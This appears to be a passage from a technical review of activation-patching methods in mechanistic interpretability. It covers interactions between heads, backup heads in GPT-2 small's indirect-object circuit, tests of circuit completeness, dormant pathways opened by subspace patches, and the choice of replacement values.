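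Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, prove a similar result for a function that returns 1 when an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1. Knowing two of the inputs does not help predict the output. Some standard interaction scores therefore give every pair a zero. Others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of ±1/4, which look like real pair interactions. Their alternative records the smallest and largest gain from restoring each component across all combinations of the others. Ten heads of GPT-2 small have 1,024 combinations, so they could compute these gains exactly. The smallest gain for head 9.6, a Name Mover Head, was negative, so restoring it made the prediction worse in at least one combination.

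### Noising every head does less damage than noising the circuit

Interactions between groups of heads can be as large as the groups' own effects. Vaidvanathan and colleagues noised three sets of heads in GPT-2 small at all token positions, using 1,000 pairs of indirect object prompts.

| Noised heads | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
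| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

The separate effects add up to 6.19, so the interaction between the two sets is about −2.5. On 860 of the 1,000 pairs, noising all the heads did less damage than noising the circuit alone, so the average is not due to a few unusual prompts.

Noising the 118 other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 once the circuit is corrupted. Wang and colleagues measured an average clean logit difference of 3.56 for this model. If the 1,000 prompts were similar, noising every head leaves the model with almost no preference between the two names, while noising only the circuit makes it prefer "John" by more than one logit. One plausible reason is that the other heads still process a sentence in which "John" occurs twice, without the circuit's signal to avoid the repeated name. The experiment doesn't show which heads are responsible,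 because the −2.5 is the sum of the interactions of every group that includes heads from both the circuit and the other 118.

The quantity that equals 1.44 here is also commonly used to measure faithfulness, or how closely a circuit reproduces the full model when everything outside it is corrupted. Researchers often choose a circuit by scoring heads separately and then test it by noising all the rejected heads together, but the separate scores do not determine the result.

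### Which heads interact with each other

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also noised selected pairs and small groups to find out where interactions come from. The four S-Inhibition Heads pass on a signal from the nine heads that detect the repeated name. All 36 pairs with one head from each group had negative interactions, from −0.004 to −0.503, as expected when one head depends on another. The strongest was between heads 8.6 and 5.5. Noising them separately lowers the logit difference by 1.21 and 1.08, but noising them together lowers it by only about 1.79.

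Backup heads should show the opposite pattern, with larger effects once the Name Mover Heads are corrupted. The table gives each backup head's noising effect in the otherwise clean model and how that effect changes when the experimenters also noise all three Name Mover Heads.

| Backup head | Behaves like a Name Mover Head | Noising effect | Change without the Name Mover Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
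| 10.10 | yes | 0.113 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | yes | 0.110 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | yes | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| 10.6 | yes | 0.177 | +0.097 |
| 10.2 | no | 0.052 | +0.260 |
| 11.9 | no | 0.045 | +0.066 |
| 9.7 | no | 0.336 | +0.028 |
| 11.2 | no | −0.359 | +0.596 |

Three of the four heads that behave like Name Mover Heads were not redundant with them on this measure. The largest changes were in heads 11.2 and 10.2, which don't behave like Name Mover Heads. Head 11.2 switched from harming the task to helping it. Similar behaviour therefore does not reliably indicate redundancy. These results don't contradict the original discovery of the backup heads, because that discovery relied on the heads' direct effects on the logits and the table gives total effects.

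An interaction is positive both when a helpful effect grows and when a harmful effect shrinks towards zero, so its sign is informative only together with the separate effects. All eight pairs of an S-Inhibition Head and a Negative Name Mover Head had positive interactions, but these heads do not back each other up. Noising head 8.6 halves the harm that the negative heads do, from −1.25 to −0.62 for head 10.7 and from −0.83 to −0.41 for head 11.10.

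Pair tests can also correct an earlier account of a circuit. Earlier work on the greater-than task described the first MLPs of GPT-2 small as a chain in which each depends on those before it, except that MLP 2 does not depend on MLP 1. A pure chain would produce only negative interactions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced MLP outputs with their averages over corrupted prompts and found that MLP 2 had positive interactions with both MLP 1 and MLP 3. Replacing MLP 1 alone lowered the score by 0.374 and replacing MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517, but replacing both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891. The two MLPs partly compensate for each other, so replacing only one understates its contribution.

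Such interactions also occur in models other than GPT-2. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared removing an attention head and an MLP jointly to removing each separately in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and found a non-negligible interaction in all three cases it tested.

### A sufficient circuit can be incomplete

Redundancy allows a circuit to reproduce the model's output while omitting components that the model uses. In the majority-vote example of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, a circuit that keeps only a bare majority of the voters scores higher than one that keeps them all if the score rewards small circuits. They consider a softer version more realistic, in which several correlated signals feed a function that saturates, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For example, suppose five components each add 2 to *x* when clean and 0 when corrupted. The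 output is 0.99995 with all five clean, 0.998 with three and 0.5 with none. A circuit of three components thus explains more than 99% of the change, although all five contribute equally to *x*.

Wang and colleagues designed a completeness test for this problem in 2022. Let *C* be the circuit, *M* the full model and *K* any set of heads in the circuit. Remove *K* from both and compare what remains:

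incompleteness = |performance of *C* without *K* − performance of *M* without *K*|

A complete circuit should give a small value for every *K*. Suppose the model has two parallel routes and the circuit contains only one. If *K* is that whole route, removing it leaves nothing in the circuit, while the model still does the task through the other route.

The 26 heads have about 67 million possible sets *K*, so Wang and colleagues tested only random sets, entire groups such as all the Name Mover Heads, and sets they built head by head to maximize the incompleteness. Every random set and every entire group gave a small value, but the sets built head by head reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. One of these sets contained two Name Mover Heads, two Induction Heads and a Previous Token Head. Because these sets were built to maximize the incompleteness, 3.09 is not typical,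 and an exhaustive search might find a higher value.

They ran the same tests on a smaller circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Mover Heads and with fewer heads that detect the repetition. On its own, this circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit fell short by 0.46. But the tests using random sets of heads and entire groups were enough to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete. Someone comparing the two circuits on faithfulness alone would have chosen the smaller one, even though it omitted more.

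Chen and colleagues derive the conflict from their three types of edge: AND, OR and additive. The smallest circuit that reproduces the output needs every AND and additive edge but only one of the OR edges into each component. The smallest set of edges whose removal destroys the behaviour needs every OR and additive edge but only one of the AND edges into each component. Selecting for few edges and a faithful output therefore favours circuits that leave out the backup OR edges.

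### Removing a known group first

The most direct remedy is to remove the main components and then test everything else again. Gong and colleagues call this conditional co-ablation. The researcher supplies a primary set *S*, such as the three Name Mover Heads, and each candidate *u* receives the score

score of *u* = size of *u*'s effect with *S* removed − size of *u*'s effect in the intact model

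They measure an effect's size by the variance of the changes in the logits, weighted by the model's original probability for each token, so adding the same constant to every logit counts as no effect.

The change in *u*'s effect equals the sum of all the interactions between *u* and the members of *S*, taken singly or in groups. With three heads in *S*, there are seven such interactions, and measuring each separately would take 16 runs. Measuring their sum takes only four: the intact model, the model without *u*, the model without *S* and the model without both. The runs of the intact model and the model without *S* are the same for every candidate *u*, so testing the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small takes 284 runs per prompt.

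Gong and colleagues evaluated rankings by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941 for the eight known backup heads. The best score that used only the intact model reached 0.665, and the best that used only the model after the removal reached 0.767. Comparing the two states therefore adds useful information. Because only eight of the 141 candidates are backups, a ranking can have a high AUC and still be unreliable at the top. The average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the list, was 0.557.

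The method also depends on knowing which heads to remove. Removing other sets of three heads that did about as much damage as the primary set lowered the AUC for the known backups to 0.40 on average, slightly worse than chance. The high AUC for all eight backups is compatible with the pair tests, in which three of them barely responded, because co-ablation counts changes to every token's logit, while the pair tests compared only the logits of "Mary" and "John".

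Adding the eight highest-ranked heads made the circuit more complete. Gong and colleagues removed the Name Mover Heads, the only choice of *K* in this test, and measured how differently the circuit and the full model responded. The gap fell from 0.47 to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit and 0.50 after adding random heads. But adding heads chosen only for their large effects after the removal reduced the gap further, to 0.18, so a small gap alone does not identify the right backups.

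They also compared removing the selected heads with removing the known backups, in both cases together with the Name Mover Heads. The resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart, against 1.24 for random heads, a modest advantage given the clean value of 2.57. The advantage was clearer across all the model's predictions, where the divergence from removing the known backups was 0.17 for the selected heads and 0.47 for random heads.

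The evidence from other circuits is weaker. In eight other models, co-ablation completed circuits for repeated text better than random heads did, but it beat adding each model's next induction heads in only five of them. Across 12 tests with different primary sets, the rank correlation between a head's score and the repair it carried was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.123.

### Searching in both directions

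Combining noising and denoising requires no known primary set, only the usual pairs of prompts, and roughly doubles the cost of a search. Chen and colleagues adapted three methods:

- **ACDC** adds the change in divergence from the clean output to the change from the corrupted output, and removes an edge only if the total is below the threshold.
- **EAP** adds the gradient estimates from the clean and corrupted runs.
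- **EdgePruning**, which learns a weight for each edge by gradient descent, trains one set of weights in each direction and averages them.

They compared the combined circuits with noising-only circuits at six sizes, from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit from GPT-2 small damaged performance more than removing a noising-only circuit of the same size, so it left fewer backups in the model. The difference was largest for EAP, which can miss every edge of an OR gate because it scores each edge while the others are intact.

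The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. At 1,000 edges on the indirect object task, two noising-only circuits differed on average by about 22 more edges than two combined circuits when found with ACDC, and by about 90 more when found with EdgePruning. The combined circuits are no more faithful, so their benefit is in completeness and stability.

Their guarantees assume that each gate feeds the output directly. An invented example with two layers of gates shows what can go wrong:

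output = (A or B) and (C or D)

Suppose the output depends on whether (A or B) and (C or D) is true, where each letter stands for a component that works in the clean run but not in the corrupted run. Noising any one component in the clean run doesn't change the output, because the other component in its bracket still works. Denoising any one in the corrupted run doesn't change the output either, because the other bracket is still false. All four components therefore score zero in both directions, although the output depends entirely on them. Finding them requires changing at least two at once.

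### Scoring sets of heads

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, address this by patching many heads together and learning which sets matter, so the researcher does not have to name a primary set. Their method, JuntaLearner, gives each head an adjustable score. At every step it draws several sets of heads, favouring heads with high scores, and noises each set. It then uses an approximate gradient to raise the scores of heads whose inclusion increases the damage. The sets start large, to expose joint effects, and shrink during training to separate the important heads from the others.

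The method also holds some randomly chosen later heads at their clean values so they can't compensate. In GPT-2 small, ordinary noising gives the Name Mover Heads as a group an effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74. Holding later heads fixed in this way reverses the order, giving 1.16 for the Name Mover Heads and 0.60 for the backups.

Holding heads fixed helps only against a backup that responds to the patch. If two routes both carry the signal in the clean run, the one held at its clean value still carries it, so patching the other has no effect. The method can detect this kind of redundancy only if it draws both routes into the same set.

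The number of runs JuntaLearner needs depends on how many steps, sets and prompts the researcher chooses, not on the number of heads. By contrast, patching every head of Llama-3.1-8B separately takes 1,024 runs per pair of prompts. *Slaying the Hydra* tested JuntaLearner on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the heads it selected damaged the intended task more than removing those selected by EAP-IG, even after subtracting the damage to other tasks. JuntaLearner did at least as well as exact patching of single heads. The main experiments covered only attention heads, and the final ranking gives each head one number, so it does not show which heads interact.

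### Learning from circuits with known answers

Edges can interact even when they enter the same component. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, derive an approximation for two edges that change the same input by small amounts Δ₁ and Δ₂. Written for falls in the output, as above, it is

*I*(edge 1, edge 2) ≈ −Δ₁ᵀ *H* Δ₂

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure at the clean input. The formula has the same form as the one for a single site and its bypass. For the component that squares its input in the path-patching example, it is exact. The two edges supply 2 and 1 of the input, and the second derivative of a square is 2, so the interaction is −(−2) × 2 × (−1) = −4. That is why the four path effects in that example added up to 16 when the total effect was only 12.

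Computing this term for every pair of edges would take a lot of computation, so Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network to predict which edges belong to a circuit. The network receives the activations from both runs and the gradients from the clean run, and passes information between connected edges. They trained it on 25 combinations of model and task with known circuits and tested it on 16 others. The median AUC was 0.946, compared with 0.926 for a version that did not pass information between edges.

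This gain is small, and Tan and colleagues point out that better knowledge of interactions is only one possible reason for it. A second method, which they fitted separately to each model and task without using known circuits, reached 0.950. Training the network also requires correct circuits, so they used small models that researchers had trained to implement a given program. No one has a list of correct edges for an ordinary language model, and the published circuits that might be used instead can omit backups.

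## Patched states the model never produces

A patch combines values from two runs, so later components may receive a combination that no prompt would give them. A change in output then shows what the network can do with that combination, but not necessarily how it processes ordinary text.

Node, path and edge patches can all create states the model never produces. If an experimenter restores the output of a head that detects the repeated "John" while the model runs on a sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie, the residual stream contains a signal about a repetition that is not in the sentence. An edge patch also makes later components receive different outputs from the same sender, which never happens in an ordinary run.

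Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that patching enough pairs this way produces a point outside the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes.

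But avoiding all unnatural combinations would make patching much less informative. Suppose component B always copies component A, and their values, *b* and *a*, are both 0 in the base run. Patching A changes both values equally, and patching B leaves *a* at 0, so a term *a* × (*a* − *b*) in the output is zero in all of these runs. To detect it, an experimenter has to set A and B to different values, with A not at 0. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows that which terms single-site patching can miss depends on the function connecting the two sites. In its idealised cases, patching can miss second-degree terms like this one if the function is a linear map plus a constant, can miss only terms of degree five or more if it is a normalisation, and misses no polynomial term if it is a softmax.

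### How a patch can activate a dormant pathway

The best-known example of a misleading combination comes from patches that replace only one direction of an activation. Let *m* be the activation in the run being patched, *m*′ its value in the other run, and **v** a vector of length 1. The patched activation is

*m* + (**v** · *m*′ − **v** · *m*) **v**

Everything at right angles to **v** keeps its old value. To change the output, **v** must differ between the two runs and must affect later components. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that **v** can get these two properties from two unrelated directions:

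**v** = (disconnected direction + dormant direction) / √2

The disconnected direction varies with the input but doesn't affect any later component. The dormant direction can change the output, but its value is about the same in both runs. Patching along the sum of the two directions changes the dormant direction's value because the disconnected direction's value differs between the runs.

Their example is a small network that copies its input *x*. It has three hidden values, *h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0 and *h*₃ = *x*, and its output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. One can think of *h*₁ and *h*₂ as the activations of a transformer's MLP and *h*₃ as the skip connection. The table shows what happens when the network runs on *x* = 1 with a patch from a run on *x* = 5.

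| Patched part | Hidden values after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| *h*₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| *h*₁ and *h*₂, each replaced completely | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| only the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂ | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| *h*₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |

The patch in the fourth row gives exactly the output we would expect if the patched part carried the input. But *h*₂ is 0 on every input, so the network never uses this route without the patch.

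### The experiment on indirect objects

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. The layer 8 MLP lies between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Mover Heads, but the S-Inhibition Heads' position signal can bypass it through the skip connection. Earlier work had found no significant contribution from this MLP.

To look for the signal, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn a direction that has the desired effect on the output when patched. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. A successful patch reverses the position signal, so the model gives "John", the wrong answer, a higher logit than the correct name. The main measure is the fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its original value. A fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

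An MLP's last step is a matrix that maps its 3,072 activations to the 768 dimensions of the stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the stream. These dimensions form the matrix's null space, which makes it possible to test exactly how much of the learned direction is disconnected.

| Patched part, last token, layer 8 | Fall in logit difference | Predictions switched |
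|---|---|---|
| All MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The learned MLP direction removes almost half of the logit difference, but patching the whole MLP makes the model slightly more confident in the right answer. Most of the direction's effect also depends on a part that cannot influence anything by itself. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect in the same test. (The stream has no exact null space here, so Makelov and colleagues counted as disconnected whatever the queries of the three Name Mover Heads ignore.)

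The strongest evidence against the MLP's role comes from a control that replaced its weights with random matrices. DAS then found a direction with an even larger effect, so finding such a direction reveals little about what the trained MLP does.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. The MLP reads the residual stream, so its activations vary with the signal, and its output matrix can write in almost any direction of the stream. Both are true whether or not the MLP takes part in the task. Such directions would also explain why editing a fact often works in layers that do not seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one MLP direction has the same effect on the MLP's output at that token as a small edit to its weights, so the edit can succeed by opening a new route.

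### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called the MLP result an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that it is an ordinary fact about distributed representations. Natural activations usually vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a useful direction can also have a component that those weights ignore.

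The reply argues that the test would even reject *h*₃ in the small network. Removing the disconnected part of *h*₃ leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the intended change. However, this figure holds only if the vector is not rescaled to length 1. The reply notes that the original code does rescale it, and expects this to make the result worse, but the rescaled patch gives hidden values of 1, 1.6 and 1.8 and an output of 5. The misleading direction also passes, because removing its disconnected part leaves a vector along the same line. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions when all three hidden values are in one layer. It works only if *h*₃ counts as a separate skip connection, because removing the disconnected part of the misleading direction then leaves only *h*₂.

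This supports a point that Makelov and colleagues concede. In reaching their verdict, they assume that an MLP and the skip connection are separate parts. One could also describe the MLP as containing two signals that normally cancel, with the patch changing only one of them. They consider this description less likely because the same argument would apply to every MLP along the route, and because the effect persists with random weights.

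In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the size of the effect. They read the 4.2% of switched predictions as a failure to find any structure, and point out that the logit difference can halve without changing the answer. That is true, but for a sentence with the average difference of about 3.5, a fall of 46.7% is about 1.6 logits, which is large for one component. They make a stronger criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on that pair, so it may not work for any other fact.

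The two sides agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the learned direction switched 70% of predictions in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS and co-wrote the reply, then became an author of the conference version (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which has the same title. That version keeps the word "illusion" but adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. It recommends searching in the residual stream because no earlier component can send a signal past the full stream at that token position, though signals can still bypass it through other positions.

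### When a part has more effect than the whole

The MLP direction had a larger effect than the complete MLP, and the learned direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than the complete stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. The effects of patching a state's orthogonal parts add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest shifts the output in the opposite direction. By this approximation, the rest of the MLP contributes about −55 percentage points, and the rest of the stream about −17.

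DAS tends to select such parts because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested it at the final state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the prompt did. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the prompt instead of maximizing the patch's effect, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

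Patching the whole state is a good baseline because it involves no training. A larger effect than this baseline does not prove that there is a dormant pathway, because two parts of the state can also oppose each other in ordinary runs.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues call a patched state divergent if it lies outside the range of natural states. They found that three common methods produce divergent states: adding the average difference between two classes, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder (a network that expresses them through a small number of features), and DAS. Whether divergence matters depends on what the experimenter wants to claim.

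Divergence is harmless to a claim about the output if later computation ignores it. This is the case for a change in the null space of the next weight matrix, or for a changed number of which later layers use only the sign. It is harmful if it activates a route that natural inputs leave inactive. In one of their constructed networks, a positive score means class A. The score is the sum of three units, and the third is silent on every natural input:

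| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B example plus the average difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The patch changes the class as intended, but only through the third unit. With a further layer, the same patch may also give class A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, where natural inputs would not give C. A small set of test prompts could easily miss this.

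To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the DAS training objective. The penalty grows with the distance between each patched state and the average of natural activations that have the values the patched state should represent. It changes the directions DAS learns but not the model's weights. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy.

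In a small artificial task, Grant and colleagues trained one version with the usual objective and another with only a modified form of the penalty. The distance between the patched and natural distributions was 0.032 for the first and 0.007 for the second, and accuracy was above 99% for both. The second also transferred better to classes it had not seen. But the penalty treats harmless and harmful divergence alike, and they warn that a smaller distance does not guarantee that hidden routes stay inactive.

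### Zeros, averages, noise or another prompt

The replacement value determines both how unnatural the patched state is and what information the patch removes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared two kinds of replacement in GPT-2 small on their number prompts, such as "The organization estimates that 25-". They replaced one head's output at a time with the output it produces when the prompt's number has random noise added or is swapped for a different number. The table shows the probability that the model continues with a number.

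| Replaced heads | Noise added to the number | Different number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All | 26.9% | 88.1% |

Heads 5.6 and 6.1 matter when the replacement comes from the noisy prompt, but hardly at all when it comes from a matched one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that these heads help the model recognise that the word before the hyphen is a number, which is information that noise destroys but another number preserves. If so, the heads help explain why the model writes a number at all, but not how it uses the particular number. Noise could also disturb the heads because it creates an input unlike any the model has seen. As Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say, there is no known correct answer to show which result is closer to the real mechanism.

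Each replacement has its own weakness:

- **Zeros** remove everything a component writes, including any constant part that later layers rely on. They can also change the final normalisation.
- **Averages** keep the constant part, but the average may be a state that never occurs. If a signal is always 1 or −1, its average is 0.
- **Noise** in the embeddings removes the kind of word as well as the particular word, and its strength is arbitrary.
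- **Another prompt** gives the component a value it really produces, but the rest of the run may not fit that value.

A matched prompt is usually the best choice for a specific question, because the experimenter knows which information has changed.

### Scores that vary between inputs

Even when the kind of replacement is fixed, a site's score depends on the pair of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured exact edge effects in GPT-2 small for individual pairs. The standard deviation across pairs was often about half the mean, and for EAP's gradient estimates it often exceeded the mean.

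The exact scores vary because the prompts differ, not because of measurement error, since repeating a run gives the same number. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 independent pairs has a standard error of only 5% of the mean. But when a search uses a cutoff to select edges, small changes in the scores can move many edges across it.

Méloux and colleagues tested this with gradient-based searches in three models. They drew 100 datasets with replacement from each set of prompts and measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either. The average overlap was 0.56, compared with about 0.8 when they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts.

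The choice of replacement value also changed which edges the search kept. For the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a search that used averages as replacement values kept 28 edges, and one that used values from altered prompts kept 16 of those 28. A search that used a separate average for each token position kept 33 edges, but only 14 of them were among the 28.

Some of the instability may reflect failed searches rather than differences in how the model works. On the indirect object task in the same model, the circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. In circuits this small, one different edge also changes the overlap a lot. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search with different replacements and reporting the overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets, with 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable.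 However, a stable score does not show that the model uses the route, because a dormant pathway may respond to a patch the same way every time.

### Telling a used route from an available one

If the model uses a route, the same part of that route should carry the information in unpatched runs and affect the output. The direction in the residual stream meets this standard. Its value clearly separates the two orders of names in ordinary runs, the S-Inhibition Heads write to it, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the Name Mover Heads' attention is most sensitive. In the MLP, by contrast, later components cannot read the part that best separates the two orders.

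Measuring how far a patched activation is from natural ones is a popular but weaker check. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its patched activations in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and nearly the same length. The patches are therefore unlikely to have disrupted the model generally, but a small change can still activate a hidden route. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags activations beyond a set distance and treats a flagged patch as harmful if it also has a large effect. That rule could reject genuine routes, since they have large effects too.

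Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested such checks by planting hidden routes in four language models. The routes were silent on all the test prompts, and switching them off let Liu and Chen identify every patch that had succeeded only because of them. On a task with gendered pronouns, the distance to the nearest natural activation did worse than chance at picking out these patches in all four models, because they tended to be closer to natural activations than the other successful patches.

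Their own check instead repeats the patch while limiting each later MLP neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same output, and measures how much of the effect disappears. When the hidden route pushed individual neurons outside their ranges, the check ranked a patch that depended on that route above another successful patch 82–100% of the time. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was new, and no version of the check solved this case in all the models.

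In the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their natural range. In one subject–verb agreement test on Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did. Liu and Chen had kept DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal in that test. The figure therefore doesn't apply to ordinary patches, but it does suggest that a search can find other routes to the expected answer in an unaltered model.
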